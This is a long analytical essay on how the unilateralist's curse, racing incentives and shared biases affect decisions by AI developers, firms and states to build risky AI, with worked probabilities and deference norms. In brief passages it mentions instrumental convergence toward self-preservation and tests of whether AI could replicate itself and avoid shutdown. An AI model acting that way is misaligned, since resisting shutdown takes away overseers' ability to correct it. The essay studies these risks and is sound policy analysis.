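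Companies that bid for oil have some protection that humanity lacks. A company that bids too much loses its own money, and it can learn from the mistake or go out of business. If a developer wrongly builds a dangerous AI, other people bear most of the loss, and an existential catastrophe may leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

### The optimizer's curse

One person choosing among several options can make the same error. Smith and Winkler show that someone who estimates the value of each option and picks the highest should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their figures, which Ben-Haim reprints, the average disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations with two equally good options, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. Multiplying the figure for five by a standard deviation of 5 points gives the 5.8 points in the AI case, because the arithmetic is the same whether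 one person estimates five equally good projects or five people estimate the same project.

The disappointment shrinks if some options really are better than others, because the best one then has a good chance of being chosen for its true value. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, it falls from 0.85 to 0.54. (Smith and Winkler originally printed 0.22 because of an error in their simulation, and fixed it in a 2007 *Correction*.) It doesn't shrink this way for the developers in the model, since they're all estimating the same thing.

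Shared errors reduce the curse. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors always match, this happens only 50% of the time, and on average the person who chooses isn't disappointed. Similarly, if all five AI developers always made the same error, at least one would build the harmful AI 34% of the time, the same as with a single developer.

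An AI developer can suffer from both curses at once. Suppose each of the five developers compares three plans for building AI safely and picks the one that looks best, though each plan's true value is −2 points. If all the errors are independent, there is a 99.8% probability that at least one of the fifteen estimates will be above zero and somebody will build. A developer that looked hard for a safe plan might therefore be more likely to build a dangerous AI than one that considered only its first idea.

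### Condorcet's jury theorem

Large groups can also judge very well by majority vote. According to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and voters err independently, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and it becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Bostrom and colleagues, who state the theorem in terms of the group's average estimate, call the unilateralist's curse its obverse.

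In the AI case, each developer is right about 66% of the time. If the five took a majority vote, they would wrongly approve the harmful AI 23% of the time, compared with 34% for one developer deciding alone. If each can act on its own estimate, at least one builds it 88% of the time. With 101 developers, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand votes, but at least one developer would be practically certain to build.

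The developers have the same information and equally good estimates under both arrangements. The arrangements differ only in how many developers must be in favour before anyone acts, which is why voting is one possible remedy. Requiring all five to agree would create the opposite problem, since the most pessimistic estimate would then determine the outcome.

### Sulphate aerosols and rabbits

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a future in which any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Nineteen consider it and decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the average global temperature falls by almost 1°.

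This can happen even if none of these nations is reckless. Suppose releasing the aerosols would do more harm than good, and each nation independently has only a 5% chance of thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one of the twenty releases them is still 64%. The others would have to live in the cooler climate, whatever they had decided.

We can't tell from the story whether the twentieth nation was wrong. If the other nineteen reached their contrary judgments separately and from equally good information, those judgments are strong evidence that it was. They are much weaker evidence if eighteen of those nations copied the first.

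Bostrom and colleagues cite the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia as a real case that clearly went badly. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have introduced them, but in 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner there, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly remarking that a few rabbits could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. One person's low estimate of the danger was enough to cause this damage, although Austin doesn't perfectly match the model's altruists because he also wanted something to hunt.

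### Joseph Rotblat in 1939

Rotblat's decision to tell colleagues about the possibility of an atomic bomb is a more difficult case. Bostrom and colleagues write that he unilaterally triggered the British bomb project, but this probably overstates his role. Many other physicists had the same idea, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. In November 1939, Rotblat asked James Chadwick, who was directing his research in Liverpool, for permission to work on it. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were studying the same question independently in Birmingham, and their memorandum of early 1940 set off the British programme, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025).

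This version of events fits the model better than the one in which Rotblat acted alone. If he had kept his vow of silence, Frisch and Peierls would presumably still have written their memorandum. Several people could have started the project, so any one person's restraint would have made little difference.

Physicists who saw the same calculations also reached different decisions. In August 1939, Rotblat showed his calculations to Ludwik Wertenstein, his former professor in Poland. Rotblat recalled in 1989, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, that Wertenstein found nothing wrong with the general idea but said he wouldn't work on a bomb himself. In a passage that The Independent quotes, Rotblat wrote that he was afraid "that someone would put the idea into practice". After Germany's rapid conquest of Poland, he reasoned that if Hitler got a bomb,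 the only way to stop him from using it would be to have one too and threaten to retaliate, as he explained in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*.

He discovered how far he had overestimated the German threat only after he joined the Manhattan Project in early 1944. He saw what an enormous effort a bomb required, and late that year he learned that the Germans had long since abandoned their project. He had therefore overestimated the value of a British bomb, which is the kind of mistake the model predicts from whoever goes ahead. One case can't confirm the model, though, and his fear was reasonable given what he knew in 1939. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether his decision was bad.

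Rotblat's reasoning also differs from the model, in which the project has a fixed value that each actor tries to estimate. For him, the value of a British bomb depended on whether Germany was building one, so he was mostly guessing what other people would do. An AI company that builds because it fears a worse actor is making a similar guess.

The museum describes Rotblat as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for moral reasons. His resignation couldn't stop the others, who tested a bomb in July 1945, although a memorandum from two physicists had been enough to start the earlier work in Britain.

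## Whether the model fits firms, researchers and states

AI development departs from the model in more ways than Rotblat's case did. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the actors care only about the common good, that any one of them can carry out the project, and that their errors are independent. They also assume that the project is worth the same whoever does it and that each actor decides only once whether to go ahead. For AI, dropping some of these assumptions weakens the unilateralist's curse and dropping others strengthens it.

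### One actor being enough

A researcher who holds a finished model's parameters can release them without anyone's help. A company that wants to train a leading model needs investors, chips and a government that tolerates the work, so several parties can stop it, which weakens the curse. In the earlier example, where building AI would lower humanity's chances by 2 points, each of five developers wrongly approves it 34% of the time, and at least one builds it 88% of the time. If each developer also needs the consent of one investor, who wants what is best for everyone and judges independently, the chance that somebody builds it falls to 47%.

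Most of that protection disappears if a developer can keep asking until somebody agrees. With ten investors to choose from, the chance rises back to 87%, because the most optimistic investor decides. A company has fewer governments to choose from, so a licensing law is probably a stronger check than the need to raise money.

The model also assumes that once one actor has gone ahead, what the others do makes no difference. But several developers can build AI, and each may add its own risk. If five developers each build an AI with an independent 6% risk, and s stays at 4%, the total risk is 29.5%, compared with 9.8% if only one builds. The real figure would be lower if their AIs tended to fail for the same reasons, or if the first AI prevented later ones from doing harm.

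### Independent errors

AI developers read the same research, hire one another's staff and train their models in similar ways, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, the five would be no more likely than a single developer to build the harmful AI. Partial overlap reduces the chance less, from 88% to 69% if the correlation between any two developers' errors is 0.5, and to 55% if it is 0.8.

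This only helps if the shared part of the error is as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, describes an early hydrogen bomb test that was two and a half times as powerful as the designers had calculated, because they had wrongly treated lithium-7, an isotope in the fuel, as almost inert. Another ten designers using the same calculation would presumably have got the same wrong answer.

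A shared bias towards optimism strengthens the curse. If all five developers overestimated the AI's value by 2 points, on top of their independent errors, each would approve the harmful AI half the time, and at least one would build it 97% of the time. A vote wouldn't remove the bias, because most of the voters would share it.

### Who joins an AI company

One likely source of such a bias is self-selection. People who think building AI would be a disaster usually don't found AI companies or work at them. Suppose many people estimate the value of the harmful AI, and only those with a positive estimate join the project. About a third of these people join, and on average they expect a gain of 3.3 points from a project that would actually bring a loss of 2. Nearly all their colleagues may agree with them, but that agreement is very weak evidence because the people who disagreed stayed away.

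Selection also affects how many actors we should count. Five companies may be building AI, but if a hundred people were in a position to found such a company, we should count all hundred, because any of them could have been too optimistic. If an AI would lower humanity's chances by 10 points, the probability that at least one person approves it is 11% with five people and 90% with a hundred.

The evidence that AI companies select for optimists is mixed. Some worried people do leave, which makes the remaining staff slightly more optimistic on average. Tan (2025) notes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping superintelligence safe, after both its leaders resigned in May 2024. Several safety researchers who resigned from leading companies that year said that commercial release deadlines were taking priority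 over safety. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic fits this pattern.

But the people who run these companies don't all give low estimates of AI risk. Amodei and Musk have both put it at 10% or more, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay on game theory. Their estimates are at least as high as the median of about 10% among surveyed researchers, and higher than the 8.3% break-even in the running example. If a filter operated on these founders, it may have selected for something else, such as confidence that their own company would make AI safer. A proper test would compare people who accepted jobs at AI companies with people who turned them down.

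Money can also bias people after they join. An employee whose shares may become very valuable has an incentive to believe the optimistic arguments, and may not notice its effect. Colleagues who own shares have the same incentive, so this bias wouldn't average out. Resigning is also expensive, as Coxon's unvested equity shows, and some worried employees may stay and keep quiet. Nobody seems to have measured the size of these effects. Marks wrote that senior employees at Anthropic are more concerned than junior ones. Senior staff presumably own more shares, so money can't have made everyone complacent.

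A large company can survive recklessness, even though careless engineering tends to produce bad products. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, uses two examples to dispute the expectation that competition will eliminate reckless companies. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing's management played down flaws in the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. Both are still giants in their industries. The website campaigns against building superintelligence, and two examples can't show that recklessness usually benefits companies.

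The opposing view is that people inside AI companies make better decisions than their critics because they know more. They have seen unreleased models and unpublished experiments, so their errors may well be smaller. Suppose the standard deviation of their errors is 2 points, compared with 5 for outsiders who have no bias. The insiders then judge the harmful AI more reliably only if their shared bias makes them overestimate its value by less than 1.2 points on average. They also have an advantage on only part of the question, since working at an AI company teaches people a lot about a, but probably not much about the chance of nuclear war or whether China would agree to stop.

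### Racing for private gain

The assumption that everyone acts for the common good fits companies badly, because they also want to beat their rivals. Economists have modelled what happens when beating rivals is companies' main aim. The prize in these models is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe but slows the firm down. When more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

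In the model, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm when the number of firms is below a critical level, and a negative one above it. Firms race even when the expected value is negative. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it was in the race, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

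A much simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how a critical number can arise. Suppose safely winning the race is worth 1 to a firm, a catastrophe is worth −9, and each firm in the race adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. With four firms the risk is 8%, and reaching AGI is worth 0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 9, or 0.20. With six firms the risk is 12%, and reaching AGI is worth −0.20. The critical number is five, at which reaching AGI is worth 0. With six firms, each firm still prefers to win, because it gets −1.08 if another firm wins.

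In the economists' model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a race with only a few firms.

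Adding competitors doesn't make every kind of race more dangerous. In Polborn's earlier model, players choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology, and a catastrophe follows if the loosest restrictions pass some unknown limit. A single developer would be fairly careful, and two competitors are the worst case. Adding more makes all of them more careful, because loosening the restrictions does less for each player's chance of winning. With N players, the incentive to loosen them is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five. In the unilateralist's curse, by contrast, adding actors always makes a harmful project more likely to go ahead.

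In Polborn's model, the player who values winning most determines how reckless all the players are. The others match that player because holding back would lose them the competition without preventing the catastrophe. The unilateralist's curse also has one extreme actor who decides for everyone, but that actor has the highest estimate of the project's value to everyone rather than the strongest desire to win.

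### When restraint can last

Self-interested competitors don't always have to race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose steady or accelerated development. The country that reaches AGI first gets A, and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the steady one has a probability x of being first, where x is less than half. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

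Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.3 and c is 10. The payoffs are then as follows, with Country 1's first in each pair:

| | Country 2 develops steadily | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 develops steadily** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

Country 1 and Country 2 are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by accelerating, whatever the other does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50, although they would have got 60 if both had held back.

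If c is 25 instead, a country that accelerates alone gets only 51, so it prefers to develop steadily as long as the other does. Economists call this a coordination game. It is stable for both countries to develop steadily, but also for both to accelerate, because a country whose rival accelerates still gains 16 by doing the same. The game takes this form when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 16 in this example.

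*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion, treating AI risk as a probability. A mutual pause is stable if the chance of losing control of the AI is more than W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the cost of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be. A reader of the essay objected that a leader who expects to die of old age without superintelligence may value winning much more. If such a leader saw a catastrophe as only three times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 25%.

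Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) that racing isn't in the racers' interest. They think it would make nuclear conflict more likely and safety research less effective, which would raise c. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the loser. If losing isn't so bad, B is higher. In the table's example, raising B from 20 to 60 lowers the dividing line from 16 to 8, so a c of 10 is enough to make restraint stable.

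They also regard international cooperation as a realistic alternative, and their conclusion depends heavily on this. In a coordination game, a country that believes its rival is accelerating still does better by accelerating too. Lower benefits and higher risks make an agreement easier to keep, but each side would still need a way to check that the other was keeping it.

Tan is more pessimistic. In Tan's model, a catastrophe costs the winner and the loser the same, so the cost cancels out when a player compares winning with losing. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of being safe, launching it costs 1, a catastrophe costs each player 100, and the loser gets nothing. A player that takes the catastrophe into account should launch only if the AI is worth more than 12.2. A player that is afraid of losing launches once it is worth 1.1. If the catastrophe cost 1,000, the 12.2 threshold would rise to 112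 and the 1.1 threshold wouldn't change.

This result assumes that if one player waits, the other will launch. If waiting made the rival more likely to wait too, the harm from a catastrophe would no longer cancel out. Tan accepts that the RAND model describes countries that can still choose whether to start a race, and applies the pessimistic result to a race already under way. But competitors in a race can sometimes agree to stop, so being in a race doesn't mean they have to launch.

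### How racing and the curse add up

Racing and the unilateralist's curse have different causes. In the curse, the actors want the same outcome but disagree about the facts, so if they all learned the project's true value, none would build a harmful AI. When a race is a prisoner's dilemma, the actors may agree completely about the facts and still race, because each wants to win. Better risk estimates would prevent the curse but wouldn't end that kind of race. Rewarding the loser as well as the winner would reduce the incentive to race, but it wouldn't correct an altruist's mistake about the project's value.

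The two can also combine. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries share the same view of the risks, and they leave differing perceptions for later work. Suppose the true value of c in their model is 25, so restraint is stable, but each country's estimate of c has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10. A country that puts c below 16 will accelerate. Each country makes that mistake 18% of the time, and at least one makes it 33% of the time. If the other country sees this, it accelerates as well, even if it estimated the danger correctly. One country's underestimate can therefore start a race between countries that would both have preferred restraint if they had known the true risk.

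Similarly, if the limit for a stable pause is 10%, the parties in the running example that put AI risk at 1%, 2% and 5% would break the pause, and those at 20% and 60% would keep it. Once one party breaks it, the cautious ones have a selfish reason to join the race.

Companies' public statements don't make it easy to tell the two apart. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because common limits would reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Amodei's proposal to limit the pace of AI by law fits that explanation, but it could also come from an altruist who worries that the most optimistic company will otherwise decide for everyone.

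### The same value whoever acts

Bostrom and colleagues assume that a project's value doesn't depend on who undertakes it. For AI it probably does, since some developers are more careful than others. The curse is weaker if the most optimistic developer is optimistic because it has the best safety methods, since the developer that goes ahead is then the one whose AI would do the least harm.

The opposite seems at least as likely. A developer that puts AI risk at 1% sees little reason to spend on safety, so its AI might actually carry a risk of 15%. A developer that puts the risk at 20% would have tested its AI thoroughly, but it never builds one. In that case, the curse makes it more likely that somebody builds, and the developer that does tends to be the most careless.

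Developers can also believe that they are safer than their rivals. Tan calls the resulting incentive to launch first the "saviour premium". It equals the cost of a catastrophe multiplied by how much higher the developer rates its own chance of building AI safely than its rival's. If a catastrophe costs 100, and a developer gives itself a 95% chance and its rival 90%, the premium is 5. Launching costs 1 in the example, so this developer would launch even if the AI were worth nothing to it. The worse such a developer thinks a catastrophe would be, the stronger its incentive to launch first.

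Tan presents this as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but it doesn't include estimation errors. A developer that really was safer would be right to take that difference into account if its rival was certain to launch. But several developers believe they are safer at the same time. Tan names Amodei, Musk and Altman as leaders who have justified building AI by saying they would handle it better than their competitors. At most one company can be the safest, so if five companies each believe they are, at least four are wrong, and this shared bias strengthens the curse.

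### A single yes or no

AI companies make a long series of decisions about what to train, how fast to go and what to release. This gives them more chances to make a mistake, but it also lets them learn before they take a step they can't undo. Suppose a developer averages two independent estimates, one made before it trains a small model and one made after. Its chance of wrongly approving the harmful AI falls from 34% to 29%. With five such developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead falls from 88% to 81%. The improvement is larger if developers can learn a lot about later models from early ones, and it disappears if the dangerous behaviour appears only in very capable systems.

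Tan predicts that smaller disasters won't deter developers, because the winner would still get the full prize. Events in 2026 partly contradict this. The attack on Hugging Face helped persuade Anthropic's Dario Amodei to call for slower development, and OpenAI later paused some of its work, though neither company gave up building more powerful AI.

Repeated decisions can also make cooperation easier. In another version of the RAND model, countries choose again in every round until one of them reaches AGI, and earn something from ordinary progress in the meantime. In the case with c = 10, accelerating gives a country an extra 6 if AGI arrives. If the chance of its arriving in a given round is 10%, restraint is stable as long as steady development earns a country at least 0.67 more per round than being the only one to accelerate. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 6 more. Restraint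 therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer. Accelerating may also earn more than steady development before AGI arrives, since customers tend to pay for the best model available. In that case, repeated decisions don't help.

### Researchers, firms and states

A researcher who releases an AI system's parameters fits the model closely. One person can do it, nobody can reverse it, and the files are the same whoever publishes them. The researcher may well be acting for the public good. Bostrom and colleagues give a similar example from the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked. Although all four had kept it secret, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. They believed that secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite and fuelled the Cold War, and that ending the secrecy was worth the risk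 of helping other countries to build the bomb.

The model fits a firm in a race less well, because the firm needs other people's money and chips, wants to win, and makes a decision that depends on what its rivals will do. The curse still explains why one unusually optimistic firm can start a race or break an agreement. Once several firms are racing, the race models probably explain their behaviour better, because a firm can keep racing even if it correctly believes that everyone would be safer if they all stopped.

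A state fits the model in part. It can act without other states' consent, and like the nation that releases sulphate aerosols, it can affect the whole planet. But governments usually put their own citizens first, and few could build a leading AI. With only two such states, the chance that at least one builds the harmful AI would be 57%, compared with 88% for five. A government can also reduce the number of actors by requiring every company in its territory to get a licence. That might replace the separate decisions of five optimistic developers with a single decision, but it would also let one mistaken government stop a beneficial project.

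### If AI is clearly worth building

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that the curse does no harm if building AI is a good idea. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the objection further, noting that they also concede the historical record doesn't clearly support restraining people who act alone.

The arithmetic gives this objection some support. Suppose good projects raise humanity's chances by 2 points and bad ones lower them by 2. If more than about 61% of projects are good, people do better on average when any one of five developers can go ahead than when a single developer decides, because more good projects get done. If nine in ten are good, the average gain per project is 1.6 points with five developers and 1.1 with one.

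However, history is a poor guide to extinction risks. Nobody would have survived to record a project that killed everyone, so a long run of successful inventions is little evidence of how often such projects go wrong. People also disagree about whether AI is one of the good projects. The party that puts AI risk at 1% would call AI clearly beneficial, but the most optimistic of five developers would often say the same about a harmful AI.

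## What a lone decision-maker owes to those who disagree

Suppose a developer knows about the unilateralist's curse and wants only what is best for everyone. It still thinks building AI would make humanity safer, while four equally competent developers think it wouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues argue that this developer should be less ready to build than its own estimate suggests.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes a principle for people who act for the common good and can carry out or block a project whatever the others think. Under this principle, they should reduce their likelihood of doing so alone "to a level that *ex ante* would be expected to lift the curse". *Ex ante* means before anyone knows how a particular case will turn out. A policy lifts the curse if, when everyone follows it, the group no longer tends to carry out or block too many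 projects.

The principle sets a target that the group can meet in several ways. Its members can share their evidence until they agree, adjust their own estimates to account for the curse, or keep their opinions and let the group decide what to do. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim that any of these is best in every situation.

The duty exists because people make mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues compare it to the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of legal authority. Raz thought a person should normally accept an authority if they would more reliably do what they already have reason to do by obeying it than by following their own judgment. A developer that never made mistakes would therefore owe the others nothing under the principle, even if they all objected, though it might still need their consent for a different reason.

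### Sharing evidence

In the earlier example of an AI that would lower humanity's chances by 2 percentage points, at least one of the five developers builds it 88% of the time. If they averaged their estimates and acted on the result, they would build it 19% of the time.

Sharing information isn't always practical, since it takes time and the actors may not know who the others are. The information may also be dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air and disagree about whether to publish. They can't ask outsiders for advice without revealing what some of them want to keep secret. An AI company that discovers a dangerous training method would have the same problem if it wanted to consult its rivals.

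People can also share all their information and still disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an experiment in which 22 people spent eight weeks reading about AI risk, making forecasts and discussing them. Half were worried experts and half were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). The median worried participant's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. At the running example's break-even of 8.3%, the two groups would have made opposite decisions both before and after the experiment.

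The institute chose these people because they disagreed strongly, so ordinary experts may be easier to persuade. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a longer tournament. Specialists and superforecasters had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views.

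Ignorance probably explains some of the disagreement among experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to share some subgoals, such as self-preservation. But ignorance doesn't explain the institute's result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones extinct.

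*Why They Disagree* similarly found that speakers on a popular podcast disagreed mainly about causes and predictions rather than morality. In principle, evidence can settle such disagreements, but it may arrive too late. The institute's participants looked for questions whose answers would come by 2030 and bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could do things like replicate itself and avoid shutdown, and they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

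People may not need to agree on a probability to agree on what to do. One sceptic in the experiment said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". Discussion also changes some minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and most of the others said it was complicated. So the five developers should probably talk, but they also need a way to reach a decision if they still disagree afterwards.

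### Adjusting the estimate

In theory, disagreement alone should make both sides change their minds. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same priors and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Priors are the probabilities people hold before seeing the evidence. Common knowledge means each person knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Roughly, each would treat the other's figure as a summary of evidence they hadn't seen, and revise their own.

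If this happened among AI developers, the curse would disappear, because they would all have the same estimate. But they probably have different priors, and a developer can't be sure that a rival's public estimate is honest. The people in the institute's experiment had eight weeks to learn one another's views and still disagreed, so at least one of the theorem's conditions, which include perfect reasoning, must not have held.

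A developer can correct for the curse without knowing what the others think. Its decision matters only if nobody else builds, so it should ask what the AI would be worth if the other four had all decided against building and its own estimate were the highest of the five.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate the size of this correction in a simple case, where the true values of projects and each actor's errors all follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above 0. With two actors, each should require an estimate above 0.54, because a project that one actor estimates at 0.54 and the other has turned down is worth 0 on average. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1.

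The same calculation gives a threshold of about 1.13 for five actors. If both standard deviations are 5 points, each of the five AI developers should build only if it expects a gain of at least 5.7 points. They would then build the harmful AI 28% of the time instead of 88%. But with this higher threshold, if an AI would raise humanity's chances by 2 points, they would build it only 73% of the time instead of 99.5%.

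In the running example, the party that puts AI risk at 5% expects a gain of 3.2 points, so it would no longer build. The parties at 1% and 2% expect gains of 7.0 and 6.1 points, so they still would. But estimates that range from 1% to 60% suggest much larger errors. If both standard deviations were 20 points, the threshold would be about 23 points, and no AI could reach it, because even a perfectly safe one would cut total risk by only 8 points, from 12% to 4%. The normal distribution fits that case badly, so the 23 is unreliable. Still, a developer could get almost any threshold by changing assumptions that nobody can check.

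To use the right threshold, a developer has to know how many others could build, how the values of such projects vary, how large everyone's errors are and whether those errors are independent. It also has to know that the others are using the same threshold. If the other four would build on any positive estimate, the fact that none of them has built is stronger evidence against building the AI, and the fifth should require a gain of roughly 16 points. But its caution would achieve little, because even if it never built, one of the other four would build the harmful AI 82% of the time.

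*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the website LessWrong, shows why it's hard to predict what other decision-makers will do. In its example, several researchers are deciding whether to publish a risky paper, and each has either a good or a bad impression of the idea. If everyone with a good impression publishes, a researcher who finds that nobody else has published should conclude that the others all had bad impressions, and stay silent. But if everyone reasons like this and stays silent, their silence is no longer evidence of what they think, so a researcher with a good impression should publish after all.

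The circle ends if each researcher with a good impression publishes only some of the time. For 15 researchers whose impressions are right 75% of the time, the essay puts the chance that each one with a good impression should publish at about 15%. At least one would then publish a harmful paper 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all acted on their first impressions. A majority vote would approve it less than 2% of the time. Rational adjustment weakens the curse a great deal in this example, but it's much less reliable than asking the others.

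Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually make these calculations, because people aren't perfectly rational and the value of a real project is rarely a single number. The essay offers slightly more hope, citing a study of federal auctions in which firms bid in impressively rational ways, though AI developers lack those firms' practice.

### Deferring in action

A developer can also go on believing that its AI is safe and try to persuade everyone else, but build it only if the group agrees. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Keeping its own opinion helps the group, because a vote works best when the voters judge independently.

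Letting only the tallest person decide would lift the unilateralist's curse. The curse arises because the most optimistic person ends up deciding, and height has nothing to do with optimism. The tallest person could still be wrong, and hardly anyone would accept the rule. Bostrom and colleagues use it to show that even an arbitrary choice of decision-maker is better than letting each person act on their own judgment.

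They suggest three more practical norms:

1. Defer to existing laws or customs, if the curse would disappear when everyone did so.
2. Promote a majority vote among those able to carry out the project, and follow the result.
3. If a vote is impossible, go ahead only if you think a majority would be in favour.

Customs can help even when they have no legal force. After two studies that some people thought could help people make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that others could misuse. People can also create a procedure where none exists. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) until they could discuss its safety. The suspension lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines. But for many international problems,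 there is no law to defer to. If every AI developer obeyed only its own government, the most optimistic government would decide for everyone.

An imagined vote requires each person to guess what the others think, and people tend to assume that others agree with them. Karger and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. An optimist who underestimated them would imagine a majority in favour of building. Bostrom and colleagues think the norm would still help, provided the optimists realise they're unusually optimistic.

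In their model with five actors, a majority vote does almost as well as perfect knowledge. The tallest-decides rule does nearly as well as the adjusted thresholds, and neither of these requires any communication. Here is how the methods compare in the AI example, if half of all projects raise humanity's chances by 2 points and half lower them by 2:

| How the five decide | Harmful AI built | Beneficial AI built | Average gain per project |
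|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 88% | 99.5% | 0.12 points |
| The tallest decides | 34% | 66% | 0.31 points |
| Each requires an expected gain of 5.7 points | 28% | 73% | 0.46 points |
| Majority vote | 23% | 77% | 0.55 points |
| They average all the estimates | 19% | 81% | 0.63 points |

Perfect knowledge would bring an average gain of 1 point. A vote falls further short of that gain here because a 2-point difference is hard to detect when errors are typically about 5 points.

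Deferring to a vote can mean going ahead. In the running example, the parties with estimates of 1%, 2% and 5% would outvote those at 20% and 60%, and AI development would proceed. The result would change if the party at 5% raised its estimate to only 9%. It also depends on giving a vote only to those able to build AI, which leaves out nearly everyone whose life is at stake.

A vote protects people only if everyone follows it. If four of the five developers accept the result but the fifth builds whenever its own estimate is positive, the chance that somebody builds the harmful AI rises from 23% to 42%. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it may be fair to exclude such a developer from the vote, because the developer would otherwise influence the others' decisions without giving up any of its own freedom.

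### Errors that everyone shares

A majority vote does well in the table because the developers' errors are independent. For the vote to go wrong, at least three of the five have to overestimate the harmful AI by more than 2 points, which happens only 23% of the time.

Suppose instead that all five overrate the AI by 3 points, on top of their independent errors, perhaps because they relied on the same mistaken experiment. An AI that would lower humanity's chances by 2 points now looks, on average, as if it would raise them by 1. Each developer approves it 58% of the time, and the majority approves it 65% of the time. The vote is worse than letting one developer decide because a majority vote makes whichever answer each voter is more likely to give even more likely. With 101 developers who shared the bias, the majority would be wrong about 95% of the time.

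Sharing evidence wouldn't solve this. If the five averaged their estimates, they would still build the harmful AI 67% of the time, since averaging reduces the independent errors but leaves the shared one. If each developer acted alone, at least one would build it 99% of the time, so a vote would still be much better. But a developer learns much less than it may seem from winning a vote among people with the same training, data and financial interests. It would learn more from people who are likely to make different mistakes.

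### Galileo and other dissenters

Many great advances came from people who defied almost everyone around them. In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues admit that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, which they call embarrassing. They suspect that dissenters' record may look better than it was, since people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also offer two replies in case acting alone really has done more good than harm.

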